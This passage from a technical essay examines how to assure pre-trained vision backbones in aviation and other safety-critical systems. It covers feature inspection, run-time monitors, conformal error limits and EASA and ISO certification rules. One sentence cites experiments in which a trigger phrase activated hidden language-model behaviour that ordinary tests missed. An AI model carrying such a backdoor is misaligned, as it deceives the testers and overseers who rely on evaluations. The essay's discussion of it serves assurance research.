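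The next task was to separate atoms that describe runways from atoms that describe the look of a particular image source. The dataset helps with this because its pictures come from four sources that show the same kind of scene in different styles. An atom for runway edges should be active about equally often in all four, while an atom for one simulator's grass should be active mainly in that simulator's pictures. The researchers measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the four activity rates divided by their mean. Two made-up atoms show how it works:

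| | Share of patches with the atom active, by source | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway edge | 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 0.14 |
| Simulator grass | 17%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 5% | 1.39 |

Valentin and colleagues labelled the more even half of the atoms "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". They then looked at the patches that most activated a selection of the atoms. The contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while the stylistic ones responded to textures and rendering artefacts.

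Finally, they calculated how much the head relies on each atom by multiplying the strength of the head's response to the atom by the atom's average amount over all patches.

### What the inspection found

The researchers compared their network with one of the same design that they trained from scratch for twice as long. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| | Pre-trained | From scratch |
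|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Share of the head's reliance on contentful atoms | 82% | 80% |

Both networks fitted the training images almost equally well, but the pre-trained one did much better on the test images. This is good evidence that pre-training helps on average with this task. However, the test images came from the same four sources as the training images, so the comparison doesn't cover a new camera or simulator. The pre-trained network's median error is also only just inside the tolerance of about two pixels, so nearly half of the test images may exceed it. The mean error is much higher than the median because of a minority of difficult images, such as those where something hides part of the runway.

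The inspection did not explain why pre-training helped. The difference between 82 and 80 per cent is well within the variation between training runs, and Valentin and colleagues say it can't account for the gap in test performance. An assessor who saw only the two inspection results would have had no reason to prefer the pre-trained network, although the other network's median error was two-thirds larger.

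The way the researchers labelled the atoms also limits what the 82 per cent can show. Because they split the atoms at the median, half count as contentful in any network, even one that has learned only textures. The reliance formula may also favour contentful atoms. Suppose the head responds equally strongly to two atoms. One is active on 4 per cent of patches in every source, and the other on 4 per cent of patches in one source and none elsewhere. Averaged over four sources of equal size, their rates are 4 and 1 per cent, so the formula puts 80 per cent of the reliance on the first atom, the contentful one, despite the head's equal response to both. Repeating the calculation with a randomly weighted head would show how much of the 82 per cent comes from the formula.

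The labels are also reliable only if the four sources differ in every respect that matters. Valentin and colleagues warn that if all four show only clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as contentful. They present reliance on content as a minimum condition for assurance, and it is useful as one, because a head that relied mostly on one simulator's grass would fail the inspection and its developers would know what to fix.

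A more complete inspection would trace every step from image to output. This has proved difficult for large networks, and Valentin and colleagues consider it out of reach for now. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

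Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In one well-known image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent were. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it is right, an assessor could study a network's own neurons without a separate dictionary that leaves up to a tenth of the variation unexplained. But even with a complete list of features, the assessor would not know how often the network fails.

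### A monitor for missing runway features

Valentin and colleagues also used the atoms to build a run-time monitor. It averages the patch embeddings, giving the most weight to the patches that the head used to locate the runway, and splits the average into at most eight atoms. It then adds up a score

*s* = *b* + the weights of all the atoms present

and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), that the image contains what the head needs. The starting value *b* can't be positive and the weights can't be negative, so the monitor distrusts an image by default and each relevant atom can only increase its trust. If *b* is −3 and two atoms with weights of 2 and 2.5 are present, the probability is 82 per cent. Without them it is 5 per cent.

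The researchers cropped the test images so that all four corners of the runway fell outside the frame, and used the results as examples the monitor should reject when training and testing it. One version of the monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms, 78 per cent of them contentful, and achieved an AUROC of 0.96.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen good image higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC of 0.96 means the monitor ranks 4 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order.

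But a working monitor doesn't compare pairs of images. It accepts every image whose score is above some threshold, and AUROC doesn't determine how many bad images get through. Consider two monitors with an AUROC of 0.96:

- Monitor A gives 4 per cent of bad images a higher score than any good image, and all other bad images a lower score than any good one. Wherever engineers set the threshold, they can't reject those 4 per cent without also rejecting every good image.
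- Monitor B gives 4 per cent of good images a lower score than any bad image, and ranks everything else correctly. Engineers can set the threshold just above the bad images, which rejects all of them at the cost of 4 per cent of the good ones.

The landing system in the earlier calculation needed a monitor that misses only one wrong position in 2,000. Of monitors A and B, only B could ever meet that requirement. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that requirements for such monitors specify a maximum false positive rate at a stated true positive rate.

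The artificial test images make the result harder to apply to a real landing. They test whether the monitor detects when the runway is missing from the image, but a more dangerous case is a visible runway that the network locates wrongly. About 64 per cent of the dataset comes from airports with parallel runways, and the researchers painted a small coloured square in the corner of these images to mark which runway the network should find. If the network located the neighbouring runway instead, the atoms for edges and markings would probably still be present, and the monitor would be unlikely to flag the error. The researchers also fitted the atoms to the same test images they later used to evaluate the monitor, so its score on new images could be lower.

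Valentin and colleagues intend the monitor to supplement other checks. Its advantage is that it identifies which expected atoms were missing, so engineers know where to start investigating a rejected image.

### Measuring distance from familiar images

A more common kind of monitor measures how far an input's features lie from those of familiar inputs. Suppose a backbone produces only two numbers per image. For familiar images, the first number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, a suitable distance for a new image with features *a* and *b* is

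√( ((*a* − 10)/2)² + ((*b* − 4)/0.5)² )

This is a simple case of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to how much the familiar data vary in that direction.

| New image | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (13, 4.5) | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| (11, 6) | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The image at (11, 6) is more unusual than the one at (13, 4.5), even though it is closer to the average in straight-line distance. Its second number is four standard deviations above average, while familiar images often vary in the first number as much as (13, 4.5) does. If the features follow bell curves, 99 per cent of familiar images have a Mahalanobis distance below about 3.0, so a threshold there would accept (13, 4.5) and reject (11, 6).

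The threshold sets the false-alarm rate on familiar images at 1 per cent, or about 12 false alarms in an approach of 1,200 images, so a practical system might react only to several alarms in a row. The threshold doesn't fix the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor misses, which depends on where the backbone places them.

Pre-trained backbones are good at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2, the family that includes the runway finder's backbone, detects unfamiliar inputs effectively. CLIP did significantly worse than DINOv2 where the categories differ only in fine detail. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP was over 90 per cent accurate at recognising unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. CLIP needed no extra training, but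 the researchers had to supply the names of the unfamiliar categories, which an engineer can't do for something nobody has thought of. Hodge and colleagues still count detecting such closely similar inputs as an open problem.

Adapting the backbone can weaken this ability. In the DINOv2 study, simply fine-tuning the backbone on familiar data made detection worse. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors built on models like CLIP, after tuning on one set of categories, generalised less well to categories left out of the tuning.

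Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, offer an explanation that applies to networks trained on a single kind of image, such as one type of medical scan. A network that sorts images into *C* categories needs at most *C* − 1 directions in feature space to keep the categories apart. Training on a single kind of image suppresses nearly all other directions, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. With three categories, almost all images end up on a plane in feature space, and an unfamiliar image that was once far from the plane now lies among the familiar ones. Starting from a backbone pre-trained on many kinds of image does not prevent this. As fine-tuning continued, the features occupied fewer directions, and with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the detector tended to accept more unfamiliar ones.

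In this case the monitor deteriorates, possibly while the system's accuracy on familiar images is still improving, whereas the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described makes the system's own answers worse in new conditions. The runway finder may be less vulnerable because its task is to locate points, its training images came from four sources, and its makers fine-tuned it gently, but nobody has tested whether it is. As a precaution, the monitor could have its own unmodified copy of the backbone, but that would take more computing power, and any blind spot from pre-training would remain in both copies.

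### Inputs that the backbone can't separate

Dietterich's doubt that anyone can guarantee the detection of novelty follows from a short piece of algebra. Write *f* for the backbone, and *x* and *x*′ for two images. If

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′), then *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(*f*(*x*′))

for every possible head or monitor *h*, because *h* receives the same numbers in both cases. Airports mark a closed runway with large crosses. If a backbone gives a closed runway the same features as an open one, the finder will locate both, and a monitor that accepts one must accept the other. More training data for the head or a cleverer detector can't help.

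Exact matches are probably rare, but near matches cause similar problems. For a linear head with weights *w*, the scores of two inputs can differ by at most the length of *w* times the distance between their features. If the features are 0.01 apart and *w* has length 5, the scores differ by at most 0.05. Larger weights would increase the difference, but they would also amplify every irrelevant variation in the features. Hodge and colleagues call the practical version of this problem a "feature gap", where two objects with very different meanings share a texture or shape.

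Detail can also disappear before an image reaches the backbone. From several kilometres away, the runway in these images may be less than ten pixels wide, and a cross painted on it would be even smaller. The monitor could instead rely on the airport's published notice that the runway is closed.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried to measure how often a network's mistakes begin in its features and how often in its head. They studied a network that sorts pictures into ten categories, using CLIP as a reference, and translated the network's features into CLIP's feature space with a linear formula. For each picture that CLIP classified correctly and the network did not, they checked whether CLIP's method could find the right category from the translated features. If it could, the features contained enough information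 and the fault lay in the head. By this test, about 60 per cent of ordinary mistakes came from the head and 40 per cent from the features. For pictures deliberately altered to fool the network, 90 per cent of mistakes came from the features.

An imperfect translation could make good features look bad, so the 40 per cent is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a large share of errors would remain after any improvement to the head. Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that describes each picture by comparing pairs of concepts, such as whether it looks more "metallic" than "hairy", and checks whether the description resembles those of past successes or past mistakes. The monitor was about 80 per cent accurate, which may be enough to help engineers find faults but is far from the one miss in 2,000 that the landing example required.

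### Safety filters for robots

Some monitors also take control, as the robot safety filters in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* do. Each filter estimates a value for the robot's current situation:

value = the smallest margin from failure that the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on

A negative value means failure is unavoidable, so the filter must act while the value is still positive. If the robot's ordinary controller chooses an action that would bring the value too low, the filter replaces it with the safest available action.

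The study tested the filters in three simulated tasks. A humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, a simple car had to avoid two obstacles, and another car had to cross an area full of hazards. The table gives the average number of unsafe moments per run, with the share of runs that reached the goal in brackets. The DINOv2 rows use the version that summarises each image in a single vector.

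| Filter's backbone | Apple and bowl | Two obstacles | Many hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.0 (36%) | 8.2 (98%) | 61.1 (100%) |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.3 (34%) | 5.0 (98%) | 48.6 (44%) |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.4 (44%) | 0.6 (98%) | 30.7 (26%) |
| Trained from scratch | 2.8 (2%) | 6.0 (98%) | 36.0 (28%) |

Fine-tuned DINOv2 features gave better protection than features trained from scratch on all three tasks. Frozen pre-trained features were often no better than features learned for the task, and some filters made behaviour less safe. With a frozen R3M backbone, pre-trained on first-person video for robotics, the car driving among hazards had 73.4 unsafe moments per run, more than with no filter. No filter eliminated unsafe moments on any task.

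Fine-tuning reduced unsafe moments for 16 of the 18 combinations of backbone and task. The study tested each filter in the same simulated environment it was trained in, so this result is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning weakens the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning could also make a filter too cautious. When driving among hazards, the car with the fine-tuned DINOv2 filter reached its goal in only about a quarter of runs. If stopping is dangerous, a safety case would have to count not reaching the goal as a failure.

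The study also gives a reason for caution about judging a backbone by inspecting its features. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise failures from each backbone's features. Classifiers that used a version of DINOv2 with all its patch embeddings kept were among the best on all three tasks, but filters that used this version did not have the fewest unsafe moments on any of them. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that assurance concerns how the system behaves, and that accurate perception is only a means to that.

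### Checking images against written requirements

Engineers write requirements in words, such as "always detect pedestrians", but a network processes pixels and features. *Fighting AI with AI*, by Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes using foundation models to connect the two. Its example is an experimental rover that, once it is following a path, must keep moving and eventually reach a traffic cone.

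1. A language model lists several precise readings of the English sentence.
2. The engineer accepts or rejects example scenarios until only the intended reading remains.
3. Software translates that reading into a logical formula about two conditions, "on the path" and "at the cone".
4. For each camera image, CLIP measures how similar the image is to a caption describing each condition. A similarity above 0.4 counts as true.
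5. A simple program follows the sequence of true and false values and reports when the rover has met the requirement.

The first three steps could help with any safety-critical software, and a person checks the result. Step 4 is the weak point because it uses CLIP as a sensor with an unknown error rate. Mavridou and colleagues describe their work as a research idea and do not report how often the 0.4 threshold gives the wrong answer. They also acknowledge that such models still struggle with complex spatial relationships, which many safety requirements involve. The rover's requirement has no deadline, so the program can confirm success but can't report failure while the rover is still on its way.

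The same method is safer when used to look for gaps in test data. CLIP could search a million unlabelled images for rain, snow or low sun and show engineers which ODD conditions they have hardly tested. An error would waste effort or hide a gap, but CLIP would not be making decisions during an approach.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) identifies the same mismatch between features and conventional specifications, and proposes a way to state requirements about the learned features themselves. This avoids translating each image into words or measurements. But the requirement then depends on the backbone, so an engineer who replaces the backbone would have to show that the requirement still means the same thing.

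### Error limits from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error limit to the output of any model, even a poor or poorly understood one. Suppose engineers fly 99 approaches with accurate reference equipment and record the runway finder's largest error on each. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 6 pixels, they can say that the largest error on the next approach will be at most 6 pixels, with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

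The proof is short. If the next approach is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to hundredth among all 100. The chance that it ranks in the lowest 95 is therefore 95 per cent. In general, with *n* calibration runs and an allowed failure probability of α, the limit is the error with rank

(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the network. A better backbone makes the limit smaller, and so more useful, but doesn't make the guarantee more valid. For example, a limit of 6 pixels is of little use to a landing system that can tolerate only 2.

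For an α of one in 10 million, the method needs at least 9,999,999 calibration runs. With fewer, the rank in the formula exceeds *n* and the method can't give a finite limit. This minimum is about a third of the 30 million runs that the 3/*p* rule requires, because the conformal guarantee is weaker. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and the set they did collect may be an unlucky one. It also averages over conditions, so it can hold even if the limit fails on every foggy approach.

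*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to requirements about the recent past, such as that a car has kept more than 10 metres from the vehicle ahead for the last three seconds and has stayed in its lane. The monitor uses images to estimate the margin by which each basic condition holds. If the smallest gap over that time was 12.5 metres, the margin is 2.5 metres. To combine conditions, the monitor takes the smallest margin for "and" and the largest for "or".

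Taking the smallest or largest of several numbers never increases the maximum error. If every margin is within 1 of its true value, so is any such combination of them, and a combined margin of 2.5 means the requirement holds by at least 1.5. Engineers can therefore calibrate the monitor once and use it for any requirement built from the same basic conditions. In tests on real driving data from the self-driving car company Waymo, the error limits held as often as the guarantee required.

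All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration data and the new data were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in conditions breaks it. Suppose the largest error was 3 pixels or less on 60 of the 99 calibration approaches, and a wet windscreen doubles every error. The 6-pixel limit then holds on only about 60 per cent of approaches. The monitor would still report 95 per cent, because its calculation doesn't take the weather into account.

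Exchangeability can also fail in ordinary use. Successive images from one approach are too alike to meet the assumption, which is why the example counts whole approaches. If the 99 approaches took place at three airports, they provide no guarantee for a fourth. Engineers could use a distance monitor to suspend the error limit whenever an image looks unfamiliar, but the monitor would detect only changes that affect the backbone's features.

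## What regulators and standards accept from pre-trained models

Test results and error limits describe one finished system, so a developer has to produce them again for the next product. A developer who builds on a pre-trained model hopes to reuse some of the evidence along with the model. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists numbered objectives for every stage of development and specifies which of them still apply when a developer reuses an existing model. The paper is non-binding guidance, but it shows applicants early what the agency will want to see.

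EASA accepts that the early layers of a deep network can learn to detect edges, colours and changes in brightness, which may not be specific to one dataset or task, while the final layers learn features specific to the task. This is a weaker version of premises 1 and 2. EASA also notes that developers expect a model that did well on its original task to do well on the next, but it doesn't count that expectation as evidence. It warns that reusing a model for a different task or ODD can lead to inaccurate results and weak generalisation.

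### Questions to settle before reuse

Objective RU-01 asks the applicant to assess the impact of reusing a trained model before building it into a product. The assessment considers:

- whether the model's intended behaviour matches the new function;
- whether the old and new ODDs are compatible;
- whether the model performs well enough for the new requirements;
- whether adequate technical documentation exists;
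- whether licences or laws restrict its use;
- how rigorous the development has to be.

For a runway finder built on DINOv2, the licence is easy to check and the performance can be measured. Comparing operational design domains (ODDs) is harder, because DINOv2's developers pre-trained it on a broad collection of web images with no operating conditions in mind. EASA assumes that developers generally train a model for a specific task on data that match a given ODD. That describes a traffic detector bought from another avionics company better than a general image encoder. An applicant could search the pre-training images for snow-covered airfields and low sun, but only if the supplier makes those images available.

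Objective RU-02 calls for a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the requirements and architecture of the component that will contain it. Under objective RU-03, the applicant must identify the model functions that the product will not use and prepare to deactivate them.

### Why a general encoder has no off switch

Unused code is a known risk in conventional software because it might run at the wrong moment. Engineers can find it and make sure that nothing calls it. They can also remove or disconnect unused parts of some learned models. A product that needs only CLIP's image encoder can leave out the text encoder, and if a detector has separate outputs for 80 kinds of object but the product needs only one, engineers can disconnect the other 79.

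A general encoder can't be divided up this way. DINOv2-S uses the same weights to compute 384 numbers for each image patch, whether the picture shows a runway or a dog. If engineers deleted the weights that matter most for dogs, the runway features would change too, and they would have a new network without the old one's test record.

Engineers can at least stop an irrelevant feature from affecting the output directly. Suppose an inspection finds a direction *d*, of length 1, that corresponds to animal fur, and the head responds to it with a strength of *w* · *d* = 0.3. Engineers can replace the head's weights *w* with

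*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *d*)*d*

The response to fur is then 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so adding more of that direction to a patch no longer changes the patch's score. But the layers inside the backbone still use whatever they compute about fur to compute the other features. The change also alters the head's response to every direction that overlaps with *d*, perhaps including some it needs for runways. An assessor might accept this as the nearest equivalent to deactivation, though EASA doesn't discuss the case.

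RU-03 is even harder to meet with language models, because a developer can't deactivate a function that nobody knows about. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, a trigger phrase switched on behaviour that ordinary tests missed.

### Credit for retrained models and for purchased ones

EASA distinguishes transfer learning, in which the applicant retrains an existing model on data for the new task, from using an off-the-shelf model without retraining. Some off-the-shelf models need converting before they can run on the aircraft's hardware, while others are ready to run and already verified on a particular platform. The table shows how many objectives remain in each case.

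| Group of objectives | Off-the-shelf model, used as it is | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and architecture (9) | All apply | All apply |
| Data (7) | Six apply, and only to a test set | All apply, with one possible exemption |
| Learning (15) | One applies, one does not, seven can be met from the supplier's documents, and six apply only if the model needs converting | All apply |
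| Implementation (11) | Six apply, and five more if the model needs converting | All apply |
| Explainability for developers | Credit from the supplier's documents | Credit from the original model, to be completed for the new one |

A developer who retrains a pre-trained model faces 42 objectives in the first four groups and may be excused from one, which concerns data preparation. The only definite credit is for explainability. RU-02 and RU-03 also apply, so starting from a pre-trained model creates more formal obligations than training one from scratch.

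These objectives require test data that cover the whole ODD and an evaluation of performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the runway finder's ODD has six parameters, such as distance, visibility and the state of the pavement, each divided into four ranges. There are 15 pairs of parameters with 16 combinations each, or 240 combinations to cover. Covering all six parameters jointly would take 4,096. Each test image counts towards 15 of the 240, so the task is manageable, but a test set that covers every pair could still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, wet pavement and a steep approach.

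The applicant must also show that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't disrupt the output, and must test the model in snow and fog and on inputs from outside the operational design domain. The main checks must be repeated on the flight hardware with the real sensors connected. The learning objectives include a quantified bound on generalisation, which the applicant checks against the test data.

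EASA's strictness about data has good experimental support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pre-training does almost nothing to correct for a coincidental pattern in the task's own data, so a developer has to examine those data just as closely whichever backbone they use. The case for keeping every learning objective is weaker when the backbone stays frozen, because freezing avoids the feature distortion that fine-tuning can cause. EASA describes freezing the early layers as the general practice in transfer learning but grants no extra credit for it. Freezing does help an applicant meet the generalisation objective, because bounds on generalisation error are tighter when only a small head is trained.

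An off-the-shelf model can earn more credit when used unchanged than when carefully adapted to the task. Using a model unchanged is an option mainly for complete detectors and for models used zero-shot, such as CLIP, because a backbone without a head can't locate a runway. It also requires adequate documents from the supplier. Without them, the seven learning objectives apply after all, and the applicant would have to account for a training process that another company ran, possibly years earlier.

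EASA explains its reasoning most clearly in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, where it states that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and process that produced it (EASA, 2026). On that view, a developer who can't describe the pre-training can't fully explain the product's behaviour.

### Moving a certified model to another airport

Applicants avoid the most repeat work when they reuse a model that EASA has already approved inside a product. If an approved function moves to another airport, EASA expects the operational design domain (ODD) to keep the same parameters with different limits. The applicant still collects, labels and checks data for the new airport, but does not have to revise the data quality requirements or revalidate the component's requirements.

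If the model's function changes, the developer must redo most of the certification work that reuse would otherwise avoid. EASA gives the example of a developer who wants to reuse an aircraft-detection model to detect drones. The requirements must be validated again, the data objectives apply in full, and the learning objectives apply again. Yet detecting aircraft and detecting drones are closely related tasks for transfer learning, and the features learned for one should help with the other.

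A model earns credit here for earlier approval for a particular use, not for the breadth of its training. Even the approved model needs fresh data for each airport, which is sensible because scores in familiar places can be poor predictors of scores in a new one.

### The proposed European rules

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA drafted them in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

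The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with them (Level 2). A runway finder that only displays a position to the pilot would be Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft while a pilot supervises would be Level 2. The proposal does not cover Level 3, in which the system operates with little or no human intervention.

EASA also limits the scope according to how severe a failure could be. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site about drone regulation, reports that EASA excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and combinations of machine learning and symbolic reasoning with a high impact on safety. EASA confirmed the general approach in a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. It said it is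 deliberately limiting how critical AI systems may be at first, and that it expects developers to retrain models offline and release each update through a controlled process.

So a runway finder that guides an aircraft to the ground in fog could not be approved under these specifications if a wrong position could cause a crash, even with a convincing argument that it would fail only once in a billion hours. The same finder could qualify as an aid for a pilot who can see the runway, but ordinary testing is enough for that use, and the argument from transferable features is least needed there.

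According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will extend it later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI. The current scope therefore excludes a cockpit assistant built on a large language model. It seems to include a vision backbone with a supervised head, although self-supervised pre-training doesn't fit neatly into either category. The accounts by 120magl and Halldale mention no special credit for pre-trained models.

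None of this is in force yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA had also not yet released a second proposal, planned for 2026, to fit the general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

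The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It argues in the same article that AI on board must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable. Taken literally, the second requirement would rule out large backbones and most other neural networks, pre-trained or not. EASA, by contrast, accepts other evidence in place of traceability.

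### Signs of a more flexible approach

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that the guidance now covers large language models and allows developers to use off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality.

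The post also describes a proposal that could matter more for pre-trained models. Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, but given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, if a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level, which sets how much evidence is needed, could be lowered by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

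This would be the first point in the process where better average performance counted directly. If a pre-trained backbone lets a warning system catch twice as many runway errors as a conventional one, the developer could cite that to argue for a lower grade. The argument would need only the average form of premise 2 and evidence from the finished system. But a system that is safer on average can still fail in a way no earlier system did, so the board would have to weigh the accidents it prevents against those it causes.

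There is already a simpler way to use pre-trained models in tools that do not run on the aircraft. In the conference paper, EASA takes the position that such a tool may need no qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. For example, a developer could use a large pre-trained model to propose labels for runway images, as long as someone checks every label. If the developer relied on the labels unchecked, the tool would need qualifying to a level that matches the risk.

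### The unfinished aviation standard

Industry is writing its own standard for learned components, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would give manufacturers and authorities an agreed method to cite, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. In June, slides from a workshop of the software-safety project ELISA, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), also gave the end of 2026 as the target. Companion documents with supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, about six months after the standard if it is on time.

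A network with frozen weights, run on the same hardware and software, can return the same output every time it receives the same image, so EUROCAE's description of AI as "fundamentally non-deterministic" is misleading for this kind of component. However, a standard that only required repeatable outputs would not help engineers forecast the network's errors.

### Car parts developed before the car is known

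ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262, the standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems. ISO/PAS 8800 also deals with errors that occur when nothing has broken, such as a camera network missing a pedestrian in an unusual coat. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from its function in the vehicle, manage the quality and completeness of the data, add measures to contain errors, and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. These requirements can't be derived for a pre-trained backbone until its function in a vehicle is specified.

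The older route for such parts is the safety element out of context in ISO 26262, which a supplier develops in three steps:

1. Write down assumptions about how the part will be used, including the safety requirements it will have to meet.
2. Develop and verify the part against those assumptions.
3. Hand the assumptions over with the part, so that the car maker can check each one against the real vehicle and resolve any mismatch.

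Engineers can at least specify the output of the electric motor that gave McDermid and colleagues so much trouble. A supplier can assume that the car needs a certain torque within a tenth of a second and test whether the motor delivers it. A backbone, however, outputs a list of numbers, and no particular list is correct until someone adds a head and defines a task.

A supplier could still make some promises about the features alone. For example, it could guarantee that a stated amount of blur never moves an image's features by more than 0.02. A car maker whose linear head has weights of length 5 would then know, from the limit used earlier, that the blur can't change any score by more than 0.1.

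If the head accepts an object only when its score is at least 0.1 above the threshold, the blur can't reverse a positive decision. The car maker could use this result without knowing how the supplier trained the backbone, which is how an out-of-context element should work.

A backbone that returned the same features for every image would satisfy the guarantee but be useless, so the supplier must also promise that the features of different things are far enough apart. To do that, the supplier has to know which things the car maker needs to tell apart, which depends on the context. The guarantee also has to hold for every image, but tests cover only a sample, and formal proofs are hard to obtain for networks of this size. Fine-tuning would also invalidate the guarantee.

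A backbone could therefore qualify only if it were frozen and its guarantees were limited to a list of disturbances. A complete pedestrian detector is a much better candidate. Its supplier can assume a range of distances, speeds and lighting conditions, set a limit on how often the detector may miss a person, and test whether it meets that limit. The evidence for the detector would then cover the backbone as a design choice.

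ISO is also drafting ISO 22440, a broader standard on functional safety and AI. According to ELISA workshop slides, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### A driverless tractor with a certificate

Industrial machinery has gone further than aviation in one respect, because an independent body has certified a machine in which AI performs a safety function. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reported on 9 December that the German testing group TÜV SÜD had certified a driverless terminal tractor running software from the British company Oxa. Such tractors tow goods around ports and logistics yards. TÜV SÜD assessed how the machine detects obstacles, avoids collisions and is protected against cyberattack, and says this is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

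The assessment followed the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. At present, the makers of many machines declare for themselves that their products meet the safety rules. Paul Newman, Oxa's founder and chief executive, told Browning that this will no longer be possible for machinery that relies on machine learning for safety. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state, will have to assess such machinery before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The Regulation refers to machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which leaves some room for dispute about whether it covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

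Browning gives no details of Oxa's perception network, so the certificate isn't evidence for or against pre-trained backbones. The article also doesn't mention the required failure rate or how much of the safety case depends on the network. On the machine builders' scale, level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the tractor's collision avoidance had to meet that level, demonstrating it by testing alone would take about three million failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years for 100 tractors running around the clock. Most of the safety case would therefore have to depend on other evidence or other sensors.

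A port yard makes certification easier than it would be for an aircraft. The operator can control who enters, map the yard in advance and keep speeds low. A tractor can also usually stop when its perception system is uncertain, an option that an aircraft near the ground doesn't have. The first certified tractors are on their way to Dubai, where live port operations will begin to show how well the assessment covered conditions in service.

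Michael Hurwitz of PA Consulting suggested to Browning that other companies could follow the same route. For products with a pre-trained backbone, much will depend on whether notified bodies ask about the pre-training data and whether a maker who bought the backbone can answer.

### One medical clearance for each use

Medicine offers the clearest example of regulators approving products known to be built on a foundation model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared software that Aidoc, which makes AI for reading medical scans, built on its own foundation model. A 2025 clearance covered finding rib fractures, and later ones covered other urgent conditions.

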